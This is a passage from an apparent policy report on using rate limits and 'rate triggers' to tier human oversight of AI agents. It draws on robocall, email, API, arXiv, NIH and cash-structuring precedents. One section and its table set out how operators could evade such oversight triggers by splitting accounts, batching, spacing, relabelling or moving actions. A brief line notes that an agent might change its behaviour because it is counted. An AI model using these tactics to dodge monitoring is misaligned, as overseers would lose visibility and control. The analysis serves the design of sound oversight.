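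Counting calls by number is also unreliable when callers can fake the number. A spammer might display a new number for each call, often with the recipient's own area code, so that each number appears to have made only one call. The FCC's 2020 order protects companies from liability for mistaken blocking only if their analysis includes caller ID authentication, which helps show whether a call comes from the number displayed (Federal Register, 2020). The companies must also apply their analysis without discriminating between callers or favouring competitors (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2020).

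Lawful callers complained that the same analysis blocked their calls. Debt collectors, pharmacies and schools have reasons to make many short calls, and a pharmacy may not discover that its reminders never arrived. The FCC first responded, in 2019, that customers who wanted such calls could opt out of blocking, but this helped little if they did not know they were missing calls.

Later rules gave callers more help. The 2020 order required each company that blocks calls to provide a single point of contact for mistakes and banned blocking calls to the emergency number 911. ACA International (2021), a trade association for debt collectors, published another FCC order whose contents list includes immediate notice of blocking, a list of blocked calls and updates on disputes. In 2025 the FCC chose a single technical code, 603+, for notifying callers that a company has blocked their call because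 of such analysis. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* generally gave companies a year from publication to comply.

Phone companies had permission to block calls for about six years before there was one standard way to tell callers that their calls had been blocked. A payment company that blocked AI agents for acting too fast could avoid this delay by giving a clear reason with every refusal from the start. The reason would matter even more for an agent than for a person, because an agent that receives no explanation may try again and raise its own rate.

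It is unclear how many unwanted calls the rulings prevented. The FCC wrote in its 2025 order that consumers still received "an unacceptably high number" of such calls, but there might have been more without the rulings.

### Texting: scrutiny before volume

American carriers scrutinize businesses before letting them send high volumes of texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers, whereas a rate trigger adds scrutiny after volume rises. In a system that AT&T and T-Mobile introduced in 2021, a business registers its identity and describes each campaign, such as delivery notices or special offers. An outside company can then vet the business and score it from 0 to 100, and the carriers use the score to decide how much the business may send.

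T-Mobile originally let businesses with the lowest scores send up to 2,000 texts a day and those with the highest send up to 200,000. A retailer with 150,000 customers on T-Mobile could therefore text them all in one day with a top score, but would need 75 days with a bottom one. AT&T instead limits each campaign's texts per minute, which controls short bursts more tightly. AI companies do something similar when they raise API limits for established customers.

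When carriers restricted each number to a low sending rate, a business could send faster by using more numbers. The industry calls this snowshoe messaging, and CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, tells senders in its guidelines not to do it. T-Mobile's daily limit applies to the whole business, so extra numbers don't increase it. A sender could still register several businesses, but each would have to pass vetting for the sender to gain much volume.

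For an AI agent, such a system would be a cap that rises with trust. A retailer might start with a limit of 100 refunds an hour and get 2,000 only after showing that it can detect a fault and halt the agent quickly. The faulty refund agent could then issue only 100 refunds an hour when it first malfunctioned. However, honest new businesses have to wait for higher limits, and a well-known company with a high limit can do a great deal of damage if its agent fails or an attacker takes over its account. Vetting a company shows who is sending the texts but provides little evidence about whether its software works.

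The carriers don't seem to have published a before-and-after measure of how much spam this prevented. Because they also introduced blocking of unregistered texts, any such measure would need to separate the effect of blocking from the effect of vetting.

### Gmail's 5,000 messages a day

Google's threshold is closer to a true trigger. Under its guidelines for email senders, which took effect in February 2024, anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours is a bulk sender. The count combines all messages from the same main domain, so a shop that sends 2,500 from its main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain reaches the threshold. The status is permanent, even if the sender's volume later falls.

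Gmail's basic requirements for all senders include at least one form of authentication, which lets Gmail check that a message comes from the domain it names. Bulk senders must use two forms, SPF and DKIM, publish a policy for handling messages that fail the checks, and let people unsubscribe from marketing emails with one click. Google also tells senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Volume determines which senders have the extra duties, but complaints and authentication have more influence on whether messages arrive.

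These duties are light for a company that already sends newsletters, which makes a permanent status easier to justify. A permanent status would be harsher for an AI agent if it required human approval of every action. Suppose the refund agent sends one email with each refund and all its customers use Gmail. It normally sends 960 emails a day, but during the fault it would pass 5,000 in two and a half hours, permanently making the retailer a bulk sender. Regulation AT's proposed exit after two quiet periods would suit such a case better.

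Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a reduction of 265 billion. This is the clearest measured effect of any threshold described here. It suggests that large senders will adopt a simple safeguard when a network they depend on requires it. But the figure measures compliance with the authentication rule, not spam, and spammers can authenticate domains they own. Some companies would also probably have adopted authentication without the rule.

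A spammer can also spread messages over several domains. Ten unrelated domains that each sent 4,000 messages a day would send 40,000 in total without any of them counting as a bulk sender. Gmail's filters make this harder because they also use a domain's reputation, and a new domain has none. Google advises new senders to start with a low volume and increase it slowly, so a spammer may have to send harmless email for weeks before a new domain is of much use.

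## What do API rate limits and submission caps show?

Phone and email networks limit traffic from strangers, whereas AI companies limit requests from their own customers. A customer's software sends requests through an API, and a program called a rate limiter accepts or refuses each one. Rate limiters use little computing power and respond quickly, so a payment company could easily put one in front of a refund agent. But most of them protect servers, and a limit that suits a server may be far too high to protect a retailer's bank account. Caps on submissions of research papers and grant applications protect reviewers' time, which is closer to the purpose of an oversight tier.

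### Tokens in a bucket

A common type of rate limiter is the token bucket. Its tokens are permits, unrelated to the fragments of text that a model generates. New tokens arrive at a steady rate, r, until the bucket holds its maximum, b. Each request spends one token, and the limiter refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. A client can start a period of length t with at most b tokens, and at most r × t more arrive during it, so the number of requests that pass is at most:

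b + r × t

If a token bucket holds 50 requests and refills at 10 a minute, at most 150 requests pass in ten minutes. A client that sends 100 requests at once gets 50 through immediately and can then send one every six seconds. If it stops for five minutes, the bucket fills up again.

Anthropic's API guide, *Rate limits*, says that the company uses a token bucket algorithm and warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute might be enforced as one request a second. A customer that sent ten requests in one second could therefore have some refused, despite sending far fewer than 60 that minute.

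Suppose a payment company gave the refund agent a bucket of 20 tokens that refills at 60 an hour. At the normal rate of 40 refunds an hour, the bucket would usually be nearly full and could absorb a small rush. At the faulty rate of 2,000 an hour, the agent would empty it in about 37 seconds and could then issue only one refund a minute. The agent would issue 50 refunds instead of 1,000 in the 30 minutes the retailer needs to stop it, and the retailer would lose $3,000 instead of $60,000.

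The limiter slows the fault but doesn't stop it. If nobody checked for a whole day, 1,460 refunds would get through, costing $87,600. The payment company would therefore need to alert the retailer when the limiter starts refusing requests, which adds a trigger to the cap.

### What should a refused client do?

A refused client normally receives error code 429 ("too many requests"), sometimes with a number of seconds to wait. OpenAI advises customers to treat this as a minimum and add a small random delay, so that clients refused at the same moment don't all return together. If the response gives no wait time, the client should use exponential backoff, waiting longer after each failure (for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 seconds) and giving up after a set number of attempts.

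OpenAI counts failed requests towards the limit per minute, so retrying immediately uses up more of the limit. Retries can also multiply when two layers of software both make them. If a program tries a request six times, and the library it uses tries three times for each of those, the service may receive 18 requests.

A refusal means the service did not carry out the request, so the client can safely send it again later. But in the refund agent's retry loop, the payment may already have gone through, so backoff alone would not prevent duplicate payments. With the delays above, the agent could still pay the same customer six times in about half a minute.

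Anthropic also returns a 429 when a customer reaches its monthly spending cap. That response gives no waiting time, and retries fail until the next month begins or the customer gets a higher cap. An agent that treated every 429 alike could keep retrying for weeks. If an oversight rule blocked an agent until a person approved its next action, the error message would need to state that approval was required, so that the agent asked for it instead of retrying.

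### Limits that protect servers

OpenAI says it limits request rates to prevent abuse such as flooding the API, to share access fairly, and to manage the load on its computers. Anthropic also wants to reduce accidental overspending. These aims require measuring how much work a customer creates for the provider, so both companies limit requests and text tokens per minute.

Anthropic's input limit doesn't count most text reused from a cache, because Anthropic doesn't have to process it again. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can therefore send 10 million if 80% come from the cache. Excluding cached text makes sense for managing capacity, but caching doesn't make an agent safer.

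The number of requests is also a poor guide to what an agent does. OpenAI advises customers who reach their request limit but still have tokens to combine several tasks in one request. A retailer following this advice could have the model approve 20 refunds in what OpenAI would count as one request.

The refund example shows how far apart the two kinds of limit can be. If each refund takes seven requests to the model and 3,000 generated tokens, the faulty agent makes about 233 requests and generates 100,000 tokens a minute. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests and 400,000 generated tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5, so the faulty agent could work four times as fast before reaching either limit.

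OpenAI also limits how quickly traffic can rise, which would be more useful for spotting a fault. A customer whose traffic rises too quickly can receive a "slow_down" error even while within its request and token limits. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, traffic can still grow about fivefold in an hour.

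If a payment company applied the same rule to refunds, an agent would need about two and a half hours to go from 40 an hour to 2,000. In the first half-hour it would issue about 38 refunds instead of 1,000. However, the rule would cause false alarms for a single agent. At its normal rate, the agent averages ten refunds per quarter-hour, and if refunds fall at random times, it would issue more than 15 in about 5% of quarter-hours. Fifty agents together would average 500, and a 50% jump would almost never happen by chance. A growth limit therefore works better on an operator's total throughput than on the action rate of one slow agent.

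### Who gets a higher limit?

AI providers generally raise customers' limits as they spend more or build up a usage history. OpenAI has three paid tiers, called Build, Launch and Grow, and moves customers up automatically once their total credit purchases reach a set amount. Anthropic bases its tiers on usage history and account standing. New customers may start in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, partly to prevent fraud. The standard tiers are Start, Build and Scale, and the limit for Claude Opus 5.5 rises from 4,000 requests a minute in Start to 13,000 in Scale. Customers can also request higher limits once they are using at least half of their current ones, according to Anthropic's support pages.

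OpenAI applies its limits to organisations and to projects within them, and Anthropic applies its limits to organisations, so neither company gives each API key a separate allowance. An Anthropic customer can set lower limits for each workspace, a division of its account, but the limit for the whole organisation still applies. *Usage limits*, from the French AI company Mistral, describes limits for each workspace that also vary by tier. If a retailer gave each of its fifty refund agents a separate key, OpenAI and Anthropic would still count their requests together. The provider can do this easily because it knows which customer pays the bill.

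These tiers give active customers more freedom, which is the opposite of what a rate trigger does. This makes commercial sense because a customer that has paid for a year is less likely to be a fraudster or to leave a bill unpaid. American phone carriers similarly let vetted businesses send more texts, but buying credit involves less scrutiny than vetting and doesn't show whether the customer can stop a faulty agent.

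OpenAI's advice to developers comes closer to a rate trigger. To guard against automated misuse, OpenAI suggests limiting how much each user can do in a day, week or month, and considering a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds the limit. OpenAI leaves the size of the limit and the content of the review to the developer.

### Spending caps and spending alerts

A spending cap stops an agent's requests once the bill reaches a set amount, while a spending alert notifies someone and lets the agent continue. Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500 in its Start tier, $1,000 in Build and $200,000 in Scale, and customers can set lower limits themselves. Mistral lets customers cap spending for each workspace. OpenAI has hard spending limits for organisations and projects, and customers can also set alerts for when they approach a rate limit.

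These caps limit the cost of using the model, which may be tiny compared with the money an agent handles. Suppose the refund agent's model usage costs one cent per refund. A normal month of 28,800 refunds would cost the retailer $288, below a $500 cap. If the fault began on the first day of the month, the cap would stop the agent after 25 hours, when it had made 50,000 refunds and paid out $3 million. An alert at $400 would arrive five hours earlier, when the agent had already paid out $2.4 million.

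A cap on the dollar amount refunded would work much better. The agent normally pays out $2,400 an hour, so the retailer could set a limit of $5,000 an hour. The fault would reach that limit in about two and a half minutes.

Caps can cause harm by stopping work that people need. A customer that reaches Anthropic's cap early in the month could lose access for several weeks unless it gets a higher cap, and all its agents would stop, including any that were working properly. Giving the refund agent a separate workspace with its own limit would keep a fault there from stopping the others. Alerts avoid this problem but depend on someone responding, and staff at Knight Capital generally didn't read the 97 emails that mentioned its fault. A cap is probably better for refunds, which can wait until morning, but an alert with a person on duty may be safer for an agent that handles urgent hospital messages.

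### How Wikipedia approves bots

English Wikipedia links the speed of automated editing to a review before the editing begins. A bot is a program that edits pages, for example to repair broken links. Under the site's bot policy, an operator must normally get approval from a group of experienced volunteers before the bot edits articles. The operator describes the task and the expected number of edits, and other editors can comment. The group often allows a trial of about 50 edits and checks the results before deciding. A substantially different task needs a new request.

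The policy also suggests that bots edit about once every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, for ordinary tasks and about twice as often for urgent ones. Bots should slow down when Wikipedia's servers are busy, so the pace mainly protects the servers and leaves the trial to protect the articles.

A bot could finish a trial of 50 edits in less than nine minutes at the ordinary pace, but the reviewers can take days to examine them. The trial is much like Osogami's limit on the number of actions between human checks. A bot generally needs approval because it is automated, even if it makes only ten edits a day, and its speed is one of the terms of that approval.

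Wikipedia's policy also covers people who edit as fast as a bot. It treats careless errors as the problem, whether a person or a program made them, and does not count speed alone as disruptive. This is sensible on a site where anyone can undo an edit and an administrator can block a faulty bot. If a bot made bad edits at the ordinary pace for half an hour, volunteers would have 180 to reverse, which would be much easier than recovering 180 refunds would be for a retailer.

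Approval also reduces routine scrutiny. Wikipedia's list of recent changes hides edits from approved bots by default, so editors can concentrate on other changes. This works as long as the bot keeps behaving as it did in the trial. A similar system for AI agents would need to repeat the trial after each major change to an agent's model or instructions.

### Two papers a month

arXiv is a website where researchers share papers before peer review, and volunteer moderators check submissions before they appear. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast people could produce papers, and moderators restricted the few who went well above it. AI tools have made that limit much less clear. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then almost doubled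 again in two years, to 40,363. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two submissions a month and three active at any time. Boboris calls this a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. The cap counts rejected papers as well as accepted ones, which makes sense because moderators spend time on both. It applies to the submitter and not to the co-authors.

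arXiv's main concern was a small group of heavy users. Gault (2026), reporting for the news site 404 Media, quotes Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, who said that a relatively small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Other authors' papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv submissions kept rising after the cap, reaching 42,152 in October, then a record and about 4% more than in September. A limit on each person therefore doesn't necessarily limit the total. If everyone kept to two papers, at least 21,076 people must have submitted that month, and the total could keep rising indefinitely if more and more people submitted one paper each.

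The cap may have reduced submissions even though the total rose. Suppose 300 people had each sent ten papers in September. A cap of two would remove 2,400 submissions, or about 6% of the total. Submissions from everyone else would then have to grow by about 11% to reach October's figure, and we can't determine from the total alone whether something like this happened. One month is also a short test, because submissions vary with the academic year. It would help to compare October with earlier Octobers, and to count each submitter's papers before and after the cap.

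The total also doesn't show whether moderators had an easier month. To find out, arXiv would need to compare the time they spent, the share of papers they rejected and the length of delays. Even then, the cap's effect would be hard to separate from those of other recent changes. Gault reports that arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author in January 2026, and in May announced one-year bans for submitting AI-generated "slop".

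The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the cap by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026) makes the more basic objection that the cap ties the pace of science to the hours volunteers have available. A researcher with AI tools may get from a question to a result in days, but a third good paper in a month has to wait along with the bad ones. Her objection is strongest for productive, careful authors, whom the cap treats the same as everyone else. A trigger that sent a third paper for closer checks would avoid this but use more of the time arXiv is trying to save.

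### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, adopted a similar cap a year earlier. It limited each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications a year, starting with those due on 25 September 2025 (NIH, 2025). NIH had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round, though it expected the cap to affect relatively few people.

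The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026), a university research office's guide to the policy, explains that an application counts once it has passed an administrative check and before peer review begins. An application that fails this check doesn't use up any of the six, but one that the investigator withdraws after peer review still counts. NIH therefore counts applications at about the time they start to take up reviewers' time. If an application has several principal investigators, it counts towards each one's limit, so they can't avoid the cap by choosing who submits it.

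Some researchers had ordinary reasons for applying often. The University of California, Davis found that about two dozen of its investigators had submitted more than six applications to NIH in the 2025 financial year. It points out that when funders award fewer grants, researchers need to apply more often to keep their staff. If each application had an independent 15% chance of success, an investigator would have a 62% chance of at least one grant with six applications and an 80% chance with ten. The cap could therefore leave an honest laboratory without funding, as well as stop someone from sending 40 AI-generated proposals.

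NIH's notice is good evidence that a few people could submit far more applications than reviewers expected. It doesn't establish how many of those applications were poor, and NIH said only that AI tools may have generated some of them. NIH also forecast that the cap would affect few investigators, but the forecast doesn't measure what the cap achieved. Any later fall in applications could have causes other than the cap, because NIH said in the same notice that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' own ideas.

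NIH has also proposed a different cap, which would limit the number of grants an investigator can hold at once. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) summarises researchers' concerns that investigators might combine their work into fewer, larger applications, or name a colleague as the formal leader while keeping control themselves.

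## How could a rate trigger be gamed?

An operator could lower its measured rate without reducing the work its agents do, much as a scientist can get round a cap on grants by naming a colleague as the formal leader. It could split the work over several accounts, batch many effects into one action, space actions to suit the averaging window, relabel actions as inconsequential, or move them somewhere they aren't counted. It could also slow its agents down, which a regulator might welcome.

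### What an operator gains

Suppose the retailer has grown and now issues 2,000 genuine refunds an hour, day and night, and a trigger at 100 an hour requires a person to monitor the agents live. At $30 an hour, the monitoring would cost about $263,000 a year. If the retailer could stay below the trigger by splitting the refunds across 21 accounts at $50 a month each, it would pay $12,600 a year instead. If a regulator caught one such operator in ten, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 million to make the scheme unprofitable on average. The retailer would save much less by evading a lighter duty, such as keeping logs.

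| Method | How the retailer might use it | Cost to the retailer | Harm that remains | Rule that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 21 accounts, each issuing about 95 refunds an hour | Extra accounts and bookkeeping | All of it, if the accounts share software | Add up accounts under common control |
| Batching | One payment file an hour with 2,000 refunds in it | Customers wait for the next file | All of it, in a single step | Count refunds or dollars instead of files |
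| Spacing | 2,000 refunds in one hour and few for the rest of the day, if the window is a day | Queues and idle hours | All of it during the busy hour | Use short and long windows together |
| Relabelling | Refunds recorded as "account corrections" | Very little until an audit | All of it | Count from records the operator can't edit |
| Moving | Refunds paid as store credit, if the rule covers only card payments | A new system and some annoyed customers | Most of it | Define the action by its effect |

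These methods all need planning, and an operator has little reason to evade its own alarm. They are therefore a bigger problem for a trigger that sets an operator's legal duties than for an alarm that catches faults.

### Twenty-one accounts with one owner

A retailer that wants to stay below the trigger needs 21 accounts, because with 20 each would issue exactly 100 refunds an hour. If the accounts all run on the same software, a fault can affect every one of them, and half an hour of wrong refunds would still cost $60,000. If the retailer had instead built 21 systems that failed independently, a fault in one would cost about $2,900 in the same time. Splitting refunds across accounts can therefore make an operator safer, but only if the systems behind the accounts are separate too.

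An aggregation rule adds together the refunds from all accounts under common control. Here the total is 21 × 95.2, or 2,000 an hour, which is twenty times the threshold. The regulator needs to link only two accounts to show that the retailer is over the threshold, since any two together issue 190 refunds an hour. But if a stricter tier began at 1,000 an hour, the regulator would have to link 11 accounts to show that the retailer belonged in it.

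The addition is easy once somebody knows which accounts to include. American banks face a similar problem when they report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge" that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must count all its domestic branches together, so a customer gains nothing by visiting two of them. The rule doesn't require different banks to combine their totals.

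It is harder to decide when to combine transactions by companies with the same owner. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can set this presumption aside if, for example, the businesses share staff and an address, or one repeatedly pays another's expenses. In FinCEN's example, two companies have the same owner and address and continually mix their money. If one deposits $6,000 and the other $5,000 on the same day, the bank should report a deposit of $11,000, but it would report neither deposit if it didn't know the companies were connected.

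A retailer could therefore put each of its 21 accounts in the name of a different company and benefit from the same presumption. A payment company might notice that all 21 draw on one bank balance or refund orders from one shop. But FinCEN expects banks to rely on information they obtain in the ordinary course of business, and a payment company under a similar rule would have little reason to look further, especially if it earned a fee on each account. It would be better to make operators declare every account they control, as Regulation AT would have made trading firms add up their affiliates' trades, and to check the declarations against the payment companies' records.

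A rule that totals actions by owner may also miss risks that come from a shared supplier. If fifty independent shops rented the same refund agent from one software company, the rule would produce fifty small totals, even though one bad update could make all fifty agents fail at once. To catch this, a regulator would also need a total for each software supplier.

### Deposits of $9,900

The American cash rule adds up transactions over one business day, so a customer can avoid a report by spreading deposits over several days. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general for the US tax authority (the IRS), gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on each of several days. Congress kept the one-day window and made it a crime to arrange transactions to avoid the report, which lawyers call structuring.

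The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* allows up to five years in prison, or ten if the person also breaks another law or structures as part of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The offence covers any amount, any number of days and any number of banks, so it applies to a customer who splits a transaction across banks or days to avoid a report.

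Whether the transactions are illegal depends on their purpose. According to TIGTA, the government must prove that the person structured transactions, knew that banks have to report cash above $10,000, and intended to avoid the report. In 1994 the Supreme Court also required proof that the person knew structuring was illegal. Congress responded by removing the word "willfully" from the statute, so prosecutors no longer have to prove this. They also don't have to show that the money came from a crime.

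This made the law easy to enforce against people who had committed no other crime. In financial years 2012 to 2015, the IRS seized $130.6 million in assets in 649 investigations that rested mainly on structuring. It used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting its owner. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations where the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration could determine the source of the money, the owners had obtained it legally. The government kept $17.1 million in 231 of these cases, an average of about $74,000 each.

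Some of these owners had probably structured their deposits, which is illegal whatever the source of the money. But investigators relied mainly on the pattern of deposits and usually interviewed the owner only after taking the money. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered it. A realistic explanation might be, for example, that a shop's insurance covers only $9,000 in cash, so it makes a deposit whenever the till reaches that amount. In October 2014 the IRS stopped pursuing money from legal sources except in exceptional circumstances. The number of structuring investigations in which it used civil forfeiture, counting both legal and illegal sources, had already fallen from 241 in the 2012 financial year to 171 in 2014, and it fell to 22 in 2015.

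FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators, clarifies that a transaction close to $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed the transaction to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule.

A similar ban for AI agents would suit the retailer with 21 shell companies, since it is hard to think of an innocent reason for them. It would be much harder to justify for a single account that issues 95 refunds an hour, because the operator might be hiding something or might have set a limit of 95 to be careful. A regulator could reasonably ask about such an account, but it shouldn't penalize the operator based on the number alone.

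PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the US Treasury is also considering higher reporting thresholds that take account of how long a bank has known the customer. An operator with a good record might likewise deserve a higher rate threshold. But this would make old accounts valuable, and an operator that wanted to split its work could buy companies that already had them.

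### One file, 2,000 refunds

Batching takes less effort than splitting and needs no false names. The refund agent could collect an hour's refunds in one file and send it to the payment company, so a trigger that counted submissions would record one action an hour. If the agent had applied the wrong policy throughout the file, all 2,000 refunds would be wrong, and the retailer would lose $120,000 at once. Batching could even weaken a requirement for human approval, because a reviewer could release the entire file with one click.

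Operators can have good reasons to batch. A file of payments is easier to reconcile with the accounts than thousands of separate payments, and AI companies advise customers to combine requests. A ban on batching to avoid the trigger would therefore be hard to enforce, so the rule has to prevent evasion through its definition of an action. If it counts each refund, or the dollars paid out, the retailer's total is the same however many files it sends. Cash reporting doesn't have this weakness, because its threshold is in dollars and combining two deposits only makes a report more likely.

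A dollar total doesn't work for messages or deletions. If the law let operators choose the unit for these, an operator could pick the one that gives the lowest count, for example by counting a deleted folder as one file.

### Forty-nine employees

French companies take on extra duties once they have 50 employees. They must share profits with employees and set up a works council, an elected body that represents staff to management. Far more companies declare 49 employees on their tax returns than 50. Economists had often taken this to mean that firms stop hiring to avoid the duties, and one study put the cost of the duties at 3.4% of France's GDP.

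Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, tested another explanation, that companies keep hiring but declare fewer people. On their tax returns, companies report the average of their headcounts at the end of each quarter. The researchers calculated the same average from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify because they list each employee separately and errors can bring heavy fines. The spike at 49 employees did not appear in the payroll figures.

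The share of companies that declared too few employees rose from about 50% just below the 50-employee threshold to about 70% at it. Many companies of every size got the number wrong, partly because they use different definitions, but honest mistakes wouldn't become more common at exactly 50. Companies with 50 employees also became more likely to omit one, companies with 51 to omit two, and so on, which brought the declared number down to 49.

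Under-reporting also seems to have helped companies avoid works councils. The share of companies with a works council in the following year jumped from about 25% to 60% as the declared headcount passed 49, but barely changed as the true headcount reached 50. Yet the law bases the duty on a full-time equivalent headcount, which is close to the researchers' second payroll measure and quite different from the number on the tax return. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that employees and unions rely on the declared figure because it is usually the only public one. Companies that under-reported grew as fast as those that didn't, which casts doubt on high estimates of the threshold's cost to the economy.

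The equivalent for an AI agent is relabelling its actions. If the operator decides which tools are consequential and reports its own total, it can list refunds as "account corrections" or leave out a tool. It could also have an employee click a button to release each refund and attribute the action to the employee. At 2,000 refunds an hour, one employee would have 1.8 seconds for each, too little to check anything. A rule could address this by counting every refund that an agent prepares, whoever clicks the button.

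Askenazy and colleagues recommend that French authorities use reliable data, such as payroll records, to enforce the law. Payment companies' records could serve the same purpose for refunds. An agent might also change its behaviour because its actions are being counted, which is another reason to take the count from a record it doesn't control.

Relabelling is harder to detect when the retailer's own log is the only record of an action, such as deleting files on its servers. An auditor could compare a sample of files before and after, but this is slow and would probably catch only large discrepancies.

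French law also shows how an averaging window can affect avoidance. Until 2019, a company had to comply if it had reached 50 employees in at least 12 months of the previous three years. A reform that year made some duties, including profit-sharing, depend on five consecutive years above the threshold. This exempts a company that hires extra people for one busy year, but a single dip below the threshold can delay the duty.

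Suppose a rule triggered oversight of an agent after five consecutive hours with more than 100 refunds each. The retailer could issue 2,000 an hour for four hours, pause for one, and start again. It would average 1,600 an hour and never trigger oversight. A rule that counted any five such hours in the past 24 would be much harder to avoid by pausing, as the older French rule was. A second trigger with a shorter window would cover a burst within a single hour.

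### Have AI developers stayed just below compute thresholds?

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways AI developers could keep work from counting towards a compute threshold, and recommends a policy for each. Developers could fine-tune an existing model, train a new model with the help of an old one, expand a small model into a larger one, or use unusually large amounts of computation when the model runs. One way to close the first gap is to count fine-tuning towards the total, as California does.

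As an illustration, *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the model makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. The developer would then pay for the extra computation each time somebody used the model, so avoiding a threshold this way would be expensive for a popular product. A developer could similarly get around a limit on pretraining loss by putting more computation into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan notes doesn't affect that measure.

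Hiding a large training run differs from using a legal gap because the model would still be over the threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that the hardware for a run spread over sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule would cost $31 million for 10^25 operations and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

There is no good evidence yet that developers deliberately keep models just below the training-compute thresholds. Researchers would need to find more models just under a threshold than the general trend in training runs would produce. Developers usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI searched for large models partly by looking for benchmark scores as high as those of models known to exceed 10^25 operations. It names two models, Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B, as just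 under that number, which is far too few to show a cluster. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model listed at 7 × 10^24 might really be at 3.5 × 10^24, or at 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Two facts in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, suggest that the company wasn't trying to avoid the duties that apply above that threshold. Some of the models were well below it, whereas a developer that wanted only to avoid the duties would normally use most of the computation allowed. Anthropic also wants a lower threshold of 10^25, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers, though he admits that the company doesn't have its competitors' figures.

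More efficient training is therefore the more likely explanation, but the effect on oversight is similar. McCandlish says that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. A regulator that looked only for deliberate avoidance would miss models that fall below a threshold because their developers have learned to train more efficiently.

Nobody outside the laboratories has a record of training runs comparable to the French payroll data, whereas payment companies already hold one for refunds.

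### When slowing down is harmless

Some ways of avoiding the trigger also reduce the harm the regulator wanted to limit. Suppose a smaller shop's agent issues 130 refunds an hour, and the shop slows it to 90 to avoid the trigger at 100. Staff have to issue the other 40, or customers have to wait. But a fault that takes 30 minutes to stop can now produce at most 45 wrong refunds, worth $2,700, so there is much less need for the live monitoring the shop avoided.

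This works only if something outside the agent enforces the lower rate. If the shop just gives the agent less work, a retry loop could still take it from 90 refunds an hour to 2,000, and the loss in half an hour would again be $60,000. The law could let an operator stay in the lower tier only if its payment company rejects refunds above 100 an hour.

Splitting and batching offer no such benefit. The retailer with 21 accounts still pays out $120,000 an hour, as does the one that sends a single file, and neither can stop a fault any sooner. A regulator can usually tell real slowing from splitting by the total. If the shop's main account falls from 130 refunds an hour to 90 while its agents still issue a total of 130, the other 40 have gone to another account.

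Changing the timing of an agent's actions can be harmless or harmful, even if the daily average stays the same. An operator that spreads a morning's refunds evenly over the day slows its agent, so a fault at any moment will do less damage before somebody stops it. If the operator instead saves up the day's allowance and uses it in one hour, the agent runs faster and a fault during that hour can do more damage.

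A French company that really stopped hiring at 49 employees would create fewer jobs, an outcome the threshold's supporters never wanted. Slowing an agent down is closer to the purpose of a rate trigger, although customers may wait longer. Regulators should worry more if the operator slows down work whose danger has little to do with speed. An agent that approves 90 business loans an hour could do far more damage than one that issues 2,000 small refunds an hour, and slowing the loan agent from 130 approvals to 90 would hardly help.

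Even for refunds, a slower agent is safer only if someone checks it. If a fault began just after the supervisor's daily check, an agent capped at 90 refunds an hour could still issue 2,160 wrong ones, worth about $130,000, before the next check.

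## How could a rate trigger be built into oversight tiers?

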